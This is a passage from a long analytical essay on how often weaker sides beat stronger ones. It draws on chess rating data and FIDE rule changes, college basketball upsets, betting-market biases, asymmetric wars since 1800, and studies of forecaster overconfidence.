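The last row has the smallest error in percentage points, but the table was wrong there by a factor of four, and the ratio matters more for judging a claim of "never". The games in that row had rating gaps of roughly 800 points, far smaller than the gap between a club player and Stockfish.

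### Real upsets and wrong ratings

A lower-rated player can be as strong as a higher-rated opponent, or stronger. Lichess gives the example of an adult rated 1900 who plays an equally strong opponent rated 1500. The rating formula expects the adult to score 92%, so he loses 8.4 rating points if he scores 50% with a draw, a normal result between equal players. Many children and teenagers are underrated in this way because they improve faster than their ratings rise. A win by such a player is an upset by rating, but it isn't evidence that a weaker player can beat a stronger one.

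The grandmaster Bartlomiej Macieja raised this point against Sonas's earlier work, and Sonas tested it. He first checked how players of each age performed against their ratings from 2015 to 2021. Players gained rating points until about age 29 and lost them afterwards, but those aged 20 to 38 stayed close to expectation, scoring the 55.2% that their ratings predicted. He then kept only games from 2022 and 2023 in which both players were in that age range.

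The distortion remained. Sonas divided the players below 2000 into 200-point groups and matched each group with the one above it. The lower group should have scored about 25% but scored 34%, which corresponds to a gap of 117 points, not almost 200. He also worked down the list in steps. By the table, players who score 24% against an opponent are 200 points weaker. But those who scored 24% against opponents rated 2000 were rated around 1700, and those who did so against opponents rated 1700 were rated around 1390. The next step led to about 1000, although Sonas had to extrapolate it because even the players at the bottom of the list scored more than 24%. Three steps therefore covered about 1000 points, which should have taken five. On the logistic curve, this changes the odds against a player rated 1000 who meets one rated 2000 from 316 to 1 to about 32 to 1.

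When Sonas put juniors and older players back into a similar calculation, his estimate of how far the ratings had stretched rose only from 38% to 42%, so juniors who are currently improving directly explain only a small part of the stretching. Sonas thinks their indirect effect is much larger. A new player whose first rating is too low takes points from established opponents, who then become underrated and take points from others. After a decade of this, a 30-year-old who has not improved may have a rating well below his strength.

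A grandmaster who loses because he slept badly is still the stronger player, and his loss is a real upset. Elo's model already allows for such variation, so upsets caused by bad days belong in the upset rate. But results alone cannot show whether a bad day or an outdated rating explains an upset, because a tired favourite's loss to a weaker player looks the same in the database as a loss between equally strong players whose ratings are outdated.

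Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, analysed 7,674,837 games played at standard time limits between January 2016 and April 2023, and recorded wins, draws and losses separately, not just the average score. His counts for games in which the two players' ratings averaged about 2000 imply the following results for the weaker player, with both colours combined.

| Rating gap | Won | Drew | Lost | Score |
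|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 | 13.9% | 23.4% | 62.6% | 25.6% |
| About 400 | 4.8% | 11.1% | 84.0% | 10.4% |

At a gap of 400 points, the weaker players won about one game in 21, and more than half of their score came from draws. An expected score of 10% therefore does not mean one win in ten games. The scores are close to the logistic formula's 24.0% and 9.1% for gaps of 200 and 400 points, but this is not independent support for it, because Milvang had first raised the ratings of players between 1000 and 2000 by a formula meant to undo the stretching.

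The split between wins and draws also depends on how good both players are. In Milvang's data, 22% of games with an average rating of 1800 were drawn, compared with 40% of games with an average of 2400. In his fitted model, a player who is 400 points weaker has a 4.4% chance of winning at the lower level and 2.8% at the higher one, but has a better overall score at the higher level (11% against 9%) because more games are drawn. A rating formula that gives only the score can therefore mislead someone who wants to know whether the weaker side can win, and not merely avoid defeat.

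### FIDE's 400-point rule

FIDE changes a player's rating by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a factor, K, which is 10 for most grandmasters. It has long limited the rating gap used to calculate the expected score. A lead of more than 400 points counts as 400, so no favourite's expected score exceeds 92%, and such a grandmaster gains at least 0.8 points for every win. The limit was 350 points until mid-2009. Sonas says FIDE introduced the limit to encourage grandmasters to enter open tournaments, where they meet much weaker players. Smerdon (2023), in *Repairing the FIDE Standard Elo rating system*, also sees a statistical reason for it, because Elo's original formula became less accurate as the gap grew.

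The limit favored strong players at first. In 2010 and 2011, players rated 2400–2599 scored 95.3% in more than 15,000 games with gaps of 412 points or more. The rule set their expected score at only 92%, so they gained about a third of a rating point per game. By 2022 and early 2023, nearly every rating group was scoring below 92% in such games, so the old limit had become more accurate than the uncapped table.

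FIDE had meanwhile tightened the rule so that, from January 2022, a player could use the limit only once per tournament. The change followed rumours in 2019 that the Czech grandmaster Igor Rausis had climbed from about 2500 to almost 2700 by playing weak opponents. FIDE went ahead even though officials had since caught him using a chess program during games. Smerdon thinks the suspected problem probably did not exist. He calculated that about 24,000 players lost points because of the change, 3.2 each on average. The English International Master Brandon Clarke lost nine and peaked at 2498, two points short of the rating he needed for the grandmaster title.

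In March 2024, FIDE restored the limit for all games. According to *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025), FIDE also adjusted the ratings of 350,000 players below 2000. This compression, which Sonas had proposed, multiplied each rating by 0.6 and added 800, so a rating of 1000 became 1400 and a rating of 2000 did not change.

Nakamura then won 11 games in the Iowa Open and the Louisiana State Championship against players rated as low as 1800. At 0.8 rating points per win, he gained about nine points while competing for a place in the Candidates tournament, the qualifier for the world championship. Emil Sutovsky, FIDE's chief executive, called this kind of play "farming". On 1 October 2025, FIDE began counting the full rating gap for players rated 2650 and above, a change it expected to affect about 70 grandmasters.

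When a grandmaster rated 2650 plays someone rated 1900, the table's expected score of 100% now applies in full. Friedel reports that the grandmaster gains no rating points for a win, loses five for a draw and loses ten for a loss. The 100% is rounded up from about 99.5%. In its regulations, FIDE calls the rating difference implied by a perfect score "necessarily indeterminate" and enters 800 points as a notional figure.

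The rounding deprives the favourite of only 0.05 rating points per win at most. The unrounded figure also seems too high, which hurts the favourite more. Players rated 2600–2799 scored 192 points in 199 games against opponents below 2000, or 96.5%. They dropped seven points, whereas at 99.5% they would have dropped about one. If the true score is 96.5%, a grandmaster whose expected score is set at 100% loses an average of 0.35 rating points per game, seven times the effect of the rounding.

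TarjeiJS reports in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of 'Stealing' Rating Points* that Macieja objected to the change partly on the grounds that the formula consistently underestimates the weaker player at very large rating gaps. He argued that top players can therefore expect to lose points whenever they enter an open tournament, which a good rating system should not predict. Sutovsky acknowledged that FIDE had run no simulations of the new rule but thought them unnecessary.

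The 199 games are weaker evidence against the table than they appear, because they date from before the 2024 compression. Some of the opponents were probably underrated, which may explain part of the seven points. The total also doesn't show how many games the grandmasters lost, since fourteen draws and no defeats would give the same score. Sonas has no major objection to the new rule, but he thinks a limit of 500 or 600 points, with an expected score of 96% or 98%, would probably match reality better than 100%.

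### The end of a losing streak in college basketball

In the American men's college basketball tournament, a committee ranks the teams in each of four regions from 1 to 16, and the top seed in each region plays the lowest seed in the first round. The lowest seeds lost the first 135 of these games, starting in 1985. In March 2018, the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) beat Virginia 74 to 54. In 2023, Fairleigh Dickinson beat Purdue 63 to 58. By the end of the 2025 tournament, the lowest seeds had won two of 160 games, or 1.25%.

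Before UMBC's game, someone who knew only the streak could have used the rule of succession to estimate a 0.7% (1/137) chance of a win in the next game, and the rule of three to get an upper bound of about 2.2%. The later figure of 1.25% lies between the two. The lowest seeds won two of the next 25 games, which is more than the rule of succession would suggest. Under that rule, the expected number of wins was only 0.18, and the chance of two or more was about 2%. The streak was also unsurprising, because a lowest seed with a 1.25% chance in every game would lose 135 in a row about 18% of the time.

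Bookmakers' point spreads were a better guide to the underdogs' chances than the streak. They made Virginia the favourite over UMBC by 20.5 points and Purdue the favourite over Fairleigh Dickinson by about 23.5. Final margins in college basketball vary around such forecasts with a standard deviation of roughly 11 points. If they follow a normal curve, UMBC had about a 3% chance of winning and Fairleigh Dickinson about 1.6%. This calculation draws on thousands of games between other teams, many of them far closer, and uses the margins as well as the wins and losses. In 1989 alone, two lowest seeds lost by one point, Princeton to Georgetown and East Tennessee State to Oklahoma. A chance of one in a million was therefore never plausible, even though lowest seeds still had no wins.

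A lowest seed had already won such a game in the women's tournament, where Harvard beat Stanford in 1998 after injuries to two of Stanford's best players. In 2017, the claim that this had never happened was still true only for the men's tournament.

Some top seeds were much better than others, so the 135 games were not repeated trials of one matchup. An estimated average upset chance of 1% across all such games is compatible with a 3% chance in one game and 0.2% in another.

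### Why bettors overrate outsiders

In most betting markets, people overestimate outsiders' chances. Bets on outsiders lose more money on average than bets on favourites, a pattern economists call the favourite-longshot bias. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias*, examined more than six million starts by horses in American races between 1992 and 2001. Backing the favourite in every race lost about 5.5% of the money staked, backing horses at random lost about 23%, and backing horses at 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61%.

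A horse at 100 to 1 has to win one race in 101 for its backers to break even. If they lose 61% of the money they bet, it wins only about one in 260. Some of the loss is the racetrack's cut, but that cannot explain why bets on outsiders lose so much more than bets on favourites in the same races. Economists still disagree about whether bettors enjoy the risk or misjudge small probabilities, though Snowberg and Wolfers favour misjudgement.

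The same pattern appears in football. *Forecasting Soccer Matches With Betting Odds* (Hegarty and Whelan) found a strong bias in the traditional market for home wins, away wins and draws in European leagues. It did not find the bias in the Asian handicap market for the same matches, where the weaker team starts with an imaginary lead that makes the bet roughly even. The bias also appears in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) studied more than 300,000 contracts on the American exchange Kalshi and found that people who bought contracts for less than ten cents lost over 60% of their money. For a five-cent contract, a loss of 60% would mean that the event happened 2% of the time instead of the 5% implied by the price.

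The favourite-longshot bias is not universal. Busche and Hall (1988), in *An Exception to the Risk Preference Anomaly*, did not find it in Hong Kong horse racing, where betting volumes were very large. Woodland and Woodland (1994) found a mild reverse bias in American baseball, where bettors slightly overrated the favourites. Long odds are therefore a rough guide to the weaker side's chance, and whether they understate or overstate it depends on the market.

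Leicester City won the English league in 2016 at pre-season odds of 5,000 to 1, and the title is often cited as an example of experts being too sure. One such win is weak evidence that odds this long are usually wrong. If bookmakers around the world offered 5,000 to 1 on 50 clubs every year, and those odds were exactly right, one of the clubs would win its league about once a century, and there would be a 26% chance of at least one win within 30 years. Showing that such odds are generally too long would require also counting all the clubs that started at 5,000 to 1 and did not win. The odds may still have been wrong for Leicester, but the title alone is not enough to show that.

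### Upset rates in different sports

Sports differ in how often the weaker team wins. *Parity and Predictability of Competitions* (Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner, 2006) compared five leagues over their whole histories, about 300,000 games in total. It counted a win by the team with the worse record at the time of the game as an upset, and a draw as half an upset.

| League | Upset rate |
|---|---|
| English top-division football | 45% |
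| Major League Baseball | 44% |
| National Hockey League | 41% |
| National Basketball Association | 37% |
| National Football League | 36% |

These upset rates depend on both how much luck the sport allows and how evenly talent is spread across the league. A league of near-equals would have an upset rate near 50% even in a sport without luck, since a slightly worse record would be almost no evidence of who was better. Early in a season the records are also based on few games, so some of these "upsets" are wins by the better team, the same measurement error that an outdated chess rating causes.

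To relate the upset rate to the final standings, Ben-Naim and his colleagues use a model in which the weaker team has the same chance of winning every game, however large the gap in strength. This is a reasonable simplification within a professional league, but it would fail badly for the college tournament. The upset rate in professional basketball is 37%, while the lowest college seeds have won about 1% of their games against top seeds. A sport's overall upset rate therefore poorly predicts the results of its most unequal games.

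The length of the contest and the number of scoring chances explain part of the difference between sports. Suppose a strong football team averages three goals a match against a weak team that averages half a goal, and goals arrive independently at a steady rate. The weak team wins about 3.7% of the time. If the match were ten times as long and the scoring rates stayed the same, the strong team would average 30 goals to the weak team's five. The weak team would then win less than one match in 30,000, because it could no longer expect to win by scoring once and defending its lead.

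## Wars between unequal sides since 1800

Long wars have often favoured the weaker side, whereas a longer football match would favour the stronger team. In one widely quoted count of wars since 1800, sides with no more than a tenth of their opponent's military power won more than a quarter of the time, and about half the time between 1950 and 1999. The count depends on how one measures power and defines victory, and it covers only conflicts that became wars. In many of the best-known upsets, the stronger side's army could still fight, but its government decided that winning no longer justified continuing the war.

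### How often the weaker side has won

The count comes from the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*. He used conflicts from the Correlates of War data set, a standard list of wars, that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces at the start of the war. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. He called a war asymmetric if the halved figure was at least five times the weaker side's, which means a ratio of at least 10 to 1 before halving.

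He counted each war as either a win or a loss for the stronger side, treating stalemates and unfinished wars as losses.

His 2005 book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, extends the count to 2003. The stronger side won 71.5% of the 200 wars and the weaker side won 28.5%. Weaker sides did better in each half-century than in the one before. The last column of the table gives the 95% range for the underlying rate, treating each war as an independent trial.

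| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% | 5–27% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% | 13–31% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% | 22–50% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% | 37–65% |

With only 43 wars, the range of uncertainty is almost 30 percentage points wide. The rise from 35% to 51% between the last two periods could be due to chance, but the rise over the whole two centuries is too large to be explained that way. The true uncertainty is greater than the table shows because wars are not independent. For example, rebels in Algeria, Cuba and Malaya all copied Mao Zedong's methods.

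These figures fit poorly with Tullock's contest formula, in which a higher m makes resources more decisive. At a ratio of 10 to 1, a win rate of 11.8% for the weaker side implies an m of about 0.9. A win rate of 51.2% implies an m slightly below zero, which would mean that extra people and soldiers did not help the stronger side. A state cannot improve its chances by dismissing most of its army, so the explanation must lie in how the two sides fought, what they wanted, or which conflicts turned into wars.

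### Same and opposite strategies

Arreguín-Toft thinks the result depends mainly on the combination of strategies the two sides use. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by attacking or blocking its armed forces. An indirect strategy aims mainly to destroy the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, which avoids pitched battles and makes the enemy lose soldiers, supplies and time. The stronger side's is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war. Most of its victims are civilians, and its methods include murder, concentration camps and bombing with no military value.

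If both sides use the same approach, he expects the stronger side to win quickly, because nothing offsets its advantage. If they use opposite approaches, he expects a long war that the weaker side wins. Guerrillas give a conventional army little to destroy, and bombing civilians tends to stiffen resistance, as German bombing did in London. Delay hurts the stronger side because its public expects an easy victory. Its leaders must then escalate or look incompetent, and pressure grows to end the war, which an invader can do by withdrawing.

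Guerrillas need somewhere to hide, such as mountains or a friendly country across the border, and a population willing to give them food and information. They also leave their farms, towns and families under enemy control, so they depend on the enemy's restraint. Arreguín-Toft therefore expects barbarism to defeat guerrillas militarily, although he argues it makes lasting political control much harder. France used torture to win the Battle of Algiers in 1957 but gave up Algeria within a few years, after the torture had turned opinion in France against the war and provoked new resistance in Algeria.

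The results partly support the theory. According to the book's figures, as reproduced in Adrien Schu's review for the French Ministry of Defence, stronger sides won 76.8% of the 151 wars in which both sides used the same approach. Weaker sides won 14 of the 22 wars with opposite approaches (63.6%, with a 95% range of about 43% to 80%). In the 2001 article, same-approach wars lasted 2.7 years on average and opposite-approach wars 4.9 years.

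The theory explains much less of the trend. Opposite-approach wars rose from 5.9% of the total in 1800–1849 to 22.2% in 1950–1998. If the weaker side's chances had stayed at 23.2% in same-approach wars and 63.6% in opposite-approach wars, this shift would have raised its overall success rate by about seven percentage points, but the rate rose by 39 points. Weaker sides also improved in same-approach wars, as Schu points out, from 7% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 32% after 1950, so something else must have changed as well.

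Arreguín-Toft's main example is the American war in Vietnam. In 1965, the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops. The United States had about ten times as many of each, which made it a hundred times as powerful by his measure, or about 50 times after halving. He divides the war into four overlapping contests.

| Contest | American approach | Communist approach | Winner |
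|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of North Vietnam, 1965–68 | Indirect | Direct, with fighters and anti-aircraft missiles | North Vietnam |
| Battles between regular units, 1965–69 | Direct | Direct | United States |
| Search-and-destroy missions against guerrillas, 1965–73 | Direct | Indirect | Guerrillas |
| Forced resettlement and the Phoenix programme of killing guerrilla leaders, 1965–73 | Indirect | Indirect | United States |

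All four results match the theory. But Arreguín-Toft says that American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969, four years before they left. North Vietnam cut back its operations and waited for American opinion to force a withdrawal. Schu objects that the war's outcome then depended on which side was more willing to continue, not on how their strategies matched.

The 2001 article also classifies Vietnam inconsistently. Its text calls Vietnam an opposite-approach war, which fits the theory, but its appendix lists it as a same-approach war, which does not. The published percentage matches the appendix. The appendix also lists France's defeats in Indochina and Algeria and the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan as same-approach wars, so four of the most famous guerrilla successes count as exceptions in the statistics. Reclassifying Vietnam as an opposite-approach war would barely change the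 weaker side's record in such wars, from 14 wins in 22 to 15 in 23.

### Stakes, aims and mechanised armies

An older explanation is that the weaker side is willing to bear greater losses. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) argues that a great power's survival is not at stake when it fights a small nation, so the war has to compete with its other political and economic goals, while the small nation has far more to lose. Suppose the stronger side kills ten enemy soldiers for every one it loses but will accept only 50,000 deaths, while the weaker side will accept a million. The stronger side gives up after losing 50,000, when the weaker side has lost half a million and is still willing to fight.

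Mack also holds that the size of the power gap determines the difference in stakes, but Arreguín-Toft disputes this. Britain believed that the safety of its empire depended on beating two tiny Boer republics in southern Africa, and American leaders came to believe that their country's credibility depended on South Vietnam. A constant power gap also cannot explain why weaker sides have won more often over time. These objections show that a country's resolve cannot be inferred from its population and army, but not that resolve is unimportant. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, concluded in 1967 that North Vietnam might have a breaking point but that reaching it would amount to virtual genocide. The United States had the weapons to do this but chose not to use them to that extent.

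How much strength helps also depends on the stronger side's aims. Sullivan (2007), in *War Aims and War Outcomes*, argues that strong states are more likely to underestimate how much they must sacrifice to win when resolve matters more relative to military strength, as it tends to when they need the other side to change its behaviour. A state can seize territory without the enemy's consent, but it cannot make a hostile population obey a government without some cooperation. The Scholars Strategy Network's profile *Patricia L. Sullivan* gives her figures for military interventions by major powers. Interventions with aims that brute force could achieve lasted 15 months on average, and 75% succeeded. Those that depended on the target's compliance lasted 36 months on average, and fewer than half achieved their main aim.

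*Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) explains the outcomes of unequal wars by armies rather than aims. It covers 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, all guerrilla wars against a state. Great powers won 81% of the ones they fought before the end of the First World War and 40% of the ones they fought after it. Other states' success rate fell from 80% to 33%.

Lyall and Wilson blame mechanisation. Nineteenth-century soldiers took their food and fodder from the people around them, often by force, and so learned who lived where and who opposed whom. Modern soldiers ride in vehicles, live on large bases and receive supplies from home, so they know less about the population. They find it harder to tell guerrillas from civilians, and make new enemies by punishing the wrong people. Lyall and Wilson estimate that in 1918–2005, moving from the least to the most mechanised quarter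 of armies halved the chance of victory, other things being equal. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of 7% to 89% for the reduction.

Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003–2004. The 101st Air Assault Division had about 68 soldiers per vehicle and sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. The 4th Infantry Division had ten soldiers per vehicle, and its patrols mostly stayed in their vehicles. The 35,000-soldier task force it belonged to sent out only 169 patrols a day. Officers told the researchers that foot patrols produced far better information. Lyall and Wilson call this evidence suggestive, not definitive. One of them had served in Iraq as a division's chief of plans.

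After 1945, states that used more than 25 helicopters against an insurgency won four of 32 wars, while the others won 41 of 103. Helicopters may have made winning harder by isolating troops from the population, but states may also have sent them mainly to wars that were already going badly.

Paul MacDonald argues that politics changed more than the fighting did. Nineteenth-century colonial powers had strong political will, little foreign opposition, local collaborators and the freedom to choose their battles, which gave them the time and resources to win. This would help explain why weaker sides did better over time, regardless of the strategy they used.

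### Problems with the coding

Population multiplied by troops is a crude measure of power. It ignores training, wealth and technology, and, as the 2005 book acknowledges, it also misses nuclear weapons and the difference between sea and land power. Gross national product might be better, but nobody kept those figures before the 1920s. Multiplication also exaggerates moderate advantages, so a state with 3.2 times its enemy's population and 3.2 times its troops counts as about ten times as powerful. Arreguín-Toft's list includes the Six-Day War of 1967 as a defeat for the stronger side, so his measure must have ranked Israel as the weaker one, though many readers would say the better army won.

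The weaker side was often stronger than its own population and army suggest. North Vietnam had Soviet and Chinese weapons. The Arab Revolt of 1916–1918 counts as a win for the weaker side, although the Ottoman Empire was also fighting the British at the time. Lyall and Wilson estimate that when insurgents had both foreign aid and a refuge in a neighbouring country, the state's chance of beating them fell by 87% in 1918–2005. Arreguín-Toft found that even without outside support, weaker sides were three times as likely to win when their strategic approach was the opposite of the stronger side's as when it was the same. Outside help therefore explains some of the upsets but does not fully account for the link between strategy and victory.

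Counting draws as defeats for the stronger side raises the weaker side's success rate. The Korean War ended near the line where it began, and Arreguín-Toft lists it as a failure by the stronger side. Lyall and Wilson record wins, draws and losses separately, but they also count draws as losses in the success rates they report as falling.

Other decisions favour the stronger side. The list counts Britain's wars in Malaya and Kenya as British victories, although Malaya became independent in 1957 and Kenya in 1963. The 2005 book added only two wars for 2000–2003, the American-led wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and its totals imply that both counted as wins for the stronger side. The Taliban returned to power in Afghanistan in 2021, so a list compiled after that might record the war there differently.

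Strategy is even harder to code fairly, because the researcher already knows who won. The definition of barbarism makes this worse because it includes strategic bombing that continues to kill civilians after damage reports have cast serious doubt on whether it works. A failing air campaign is therefore more likely to count as indirect, and the theory predicts that an indirect attack on a conventional defence will fail.

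Wars in which strategies changed raise a similar problem. Arreguín-Toft found such changes in 29 of the 173 wars he could classify, and he used the last pairing of strategies to represent the whole war. But a side may adopt its final strategy because it is winning or losing. One participant in *How David Beats Goliath*, an online discussion of these figures, suggested that several people who did not know the hypothesis should classify the wars independently. Mechanisation has an advantage here because Lyall and Wilson could measure it from the army's equipment in the year before each war.

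### Which conflicts become wars and enter the record

Weaker sides that expect to lose often submit without fighting. A small state may hand over a province, and an unhappy population may pay its taxes rather than rebel. The weaker sides that do fight are more likely to have mountainous terrain, allies or a good plan. Because of this selection effect, weaker sides can win a much larger share of actual wars than they would if all of them fought.

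Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 disputes the weaker side would have a 2% chance of winning a war, and in the other 100 it would have a 40% chance. If every dispute led to war, weaker sides would win 58 wars, or about 6%. If the weaker side gave in without fighting in nine-tenths of the 900 disputes, there would be 190 wars and weaker sides would win about 42 of them, or 22%, even though no side's chances of winning a given war had changed.

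The same effect distorts the figures for strategy. Participants in "How David Beats Goliath" suggested that underdogs may choose unconventional methods only when they have thought of a promising one. A people on an open plain with no friendly neighbours could not expect a 63.6% chance of victory by taking up guerrilla warfare, because the groups that succeeded with it had reasons to choose it. Another participant objected that if weaker sides win 63.6% of the time, a stronger side should give up its resources to become the weaker one. That follows only if any weak side would have the same chance.

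Missing records also inflate the weaker side's success rate. A revolt that an army crushes in a week may never reach 1,000 deaths, and the victims may leave no account of it. Lyall and Wilson found 105 insurgencies before 1900 and consider this an undercount, especially of cases where the state destroyed the rebels and their whole society. If Arreguín-Toft's data were missing 50 crushed revolts from 1850–1899, the weaker side's success rate for that period would be 12.5% instead of 20.5%, and the rise since then would be even steeper.

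Stronger sides also choose their wars, which has the opposite effect. In the example, a strong side that avoided all 100 dangerous disputes would face upsets only 2% of the time. Penn State's *Doctoral Dissertation Research*, a project description on major powers and limited war, notes that great powers pick the targets of their interventions, which makes their defeats harder to explain. They must often have misjudged either the enemy or their own patience. If MacDonald is right that colonial powers could once choose their battles more freely, some of the change since 1800 reflects which wars they entered rather than how well weaker sides fought.

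Nobody knows the size of these effects, because there is no list of the wars that weaker sides decided not to fight. The 28.5% figure covers only wars that were fought, so it is a poor estimate for a weak side still deciding whether to resist, and a worse one for a side with no refuge or allies.

### How well power predicts the winner

The side with more people and soldiers won 88% of Arreguín-Toft's wars in 1800–1849 but only 49% in 1950–1999. Great powers fighting insurgents after the First World War won even less often. The most powerful nations did better in military operations in general. Sullivan found that they achieved their objectives in 61% of their operations after the Second World War, according to the University of Georgia's *Power play*.

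More elaborate measures do not solve the problem. Lyall and Wilson tested an index that combines a state's share of the world's population, energy use, iron production, military spending and troops. States with higher scores were more likely to defeat insurgents before 1918. The main model for 1918–2005 shows no clear effect, but one of the models for the years after 1945 does. The index also covers only the state and not the rebels, whose strength is not recorded in any yearbook.

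Power may predict the outcomes of wars between states better than those of civil wars. This is the usual view among researchers, who explain civil wars more by each side's ability to win over civilians, according to Aronson, Huth and colleagues (2015). Aronson and colleagues disagree and argue that material capability matters in civil wars too. Either way, Sullivan's figures suggest that asking about the stronger side's aim would often help a forecaster more than measuring the power ratio more precisely.

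### What the weaker sides won

The data sets record only who won, so they don't show how many weaker sides destroyed their enemy's forces. In many of the best-known cases, the weaker side did not. The United States in Vietnam, the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and France in Algeria each gave up a limited aim abroad while most of their armed forces remained intact. Their opponents only had to survive, because these states could leave. Lyall and Wilson note that a state can win all or most of its battles against insurgents and still lose the war.

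There are exceptions. Castro's rebels overthrew the Cuban government in 1959, and the Chinese communists drove the Nationalists off the mainland in 1949. Japan destroyed much of Russia's navy in 1904–1905, and Israel defeated its neighbours' armies in 1967. But the rebels in Cuba and China were fighting governments that had lost much of their people's support, and Japan and Israel did not try to conquer their larger opponents.

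The record is good evidence against the claim that a side with a tenth of its enemy's resources can never achieve its aims. It is much weaker evidence that such a side could conquer its enemy, or survive one that is determined to destroy it and has no reason to leave. Guerrillas have relied on opponents who cared about losses, had other priorities, and either needed the population or would not kill it. Arreguín-Toft expects guerrillas to lose when the enemy ignores all restraint. In the war of 1830–1859, the Murids of the Caucasus raided Russian forts, then disappeared into the beech forests of Chechnya. The Russians cut down the forests, brought up heavy artillery and destroyed the Murids' mountain strongholds.

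## How forecasters have done on unequal contests

In several studies, people were far too confident, and between a tenth and a third of their near-certain judgments were false. But these studies seldom covered contests between very unequal opponents, and one group of intelligence analysts was not confident enough. Forecasts of actual contests have both underestimated and overestimated the weaker side. Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, said in 1988 that no computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and one did so the same year. In 1991, many people expected Iraq's army to put up a much harder fight against the American-led coalition than it did.

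### How often people are wrong when they are certain

In 1977, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments on extreme confidence. In one, people judged, for pairs of causes of death such as leukaemia and drowning, which killed more Americans. They then gave odds that they were right, sometimes as high as a million to one.

Philip Tetlock, another psychologist, spent almost 20 years collecting experts' forecasts about politics and economics. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that each expert rated three possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining ground at the next election. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, a later book about his research, Tetlock analysed 82,361 predictions by 284 experts.

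*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), the largest study of military and security officials, tested 1,894 of them, from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, at four institutions that train senior officers. Most questions were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Some were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

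| Who judged | What they claimed | How often they were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers in the 1977 experiment | Odds of 100 to 1 that they were right | 27% |
| The same volunteers | Odds from 10,000 to 1 up to a million to 1 | 10–15% |
| Tetlock's experts | An event had little or no chance | about 15% |
| Tetlock's experts | An event was a sure thing | about 27% |
| Friedman's officials | A chance of exactly 0% or 100% | more than 25% |
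| Friedman's officials | "Almost certain" | 32% |
| Friedman's officials | "Remote chance" | 12% |

When volunteers gave odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were wrong at least a thousand times as often as those odds implied. They were right more often on these answers than on answers at 100 to 1, but accuracy rose only modestly between 100 to 1 and a million to 1. Fischhoff and his colleagues gave another group a lecture on probability and odds before the test, and those people were overconfident too.

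Tetlock's scale was coarse. An expert who gave an outcome a 3% chance had to choose between 0 and 1, so some of the zeros meant "unlikely" rather than "impossible". Rounding might explain a failure rate of up to about 5%, but not 15%. The same review repeats Tetlock's comparison of his experts with a dart-throwing chimp. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues complain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. The experts struggled to beat forecasters from other fields and, on some topics, simple extrapolation, but the study did not show that they might as well have guessed.

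Friedman's officials were more accurate when they called something unlikely than when they called it likely. Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, and statements they gave a 90% chance were false 43% of the time. To check that the wording of particular questions did not cause this, Friedman asked half the participants how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked the other half the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110%.

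The same thing could happen with a contest. People asked "How likely is the weaker side to win?" think of ways it might win, and people asked the reverse question think of ways the favourite might. A forecaster can guard against this by answering both questions and checking that the answers add up to 100%.

Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the officials' judgments. Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. The officials who had read the material scored 0.274 and the others 0.291. Both groups did worse than someone who answered 50% to every question, who would score 0.25.

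Researchers pick questions that many people get wrong, because a quiz with obvious answers would be useless. The results therefore don't mean that people are wrong a quarter of the time when they say a club player will lose to Stockfish. Friedman advises security professionals to treat an outcome they consider unlikely as closer to 40% than to 10%. That may be good advice about the questions in the survey, but it would give the club player something like Mr Humman's 40% chance against an International Master, even though Stockfish is far stronger.

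### Intelligence analysts who were not confident enough

Canadian intelligence analysts did much better than Friedman's officials. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, collected 1,514 forecasts from about six years of the analysts' reports. Each forecast had a probability on a nine-step scale from 0 to 10 out of 10, and subject experts later recorded what had happened. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

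The analysts were underconfident. Events they called unlikely happened less often than they predicted, and events they called likely happened more often than they predicted. They were more underconfident on difficult forecasts and on those that mattered more to policymakers, which suggests that they became more cautious when a mistake would have had worse consequences.

Mandel and Barnes corrected the forecasts after the fact with the formula

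t = f^a/(f^a + (1 − f)^a)

where f is the original probability and t the corrected one. This has the same form as Tullock's contest function, and it raises the odds to the power a. The best value of a was 2.2. A forecast of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, then becomes odds of about 1 to 126, or 0.8%.

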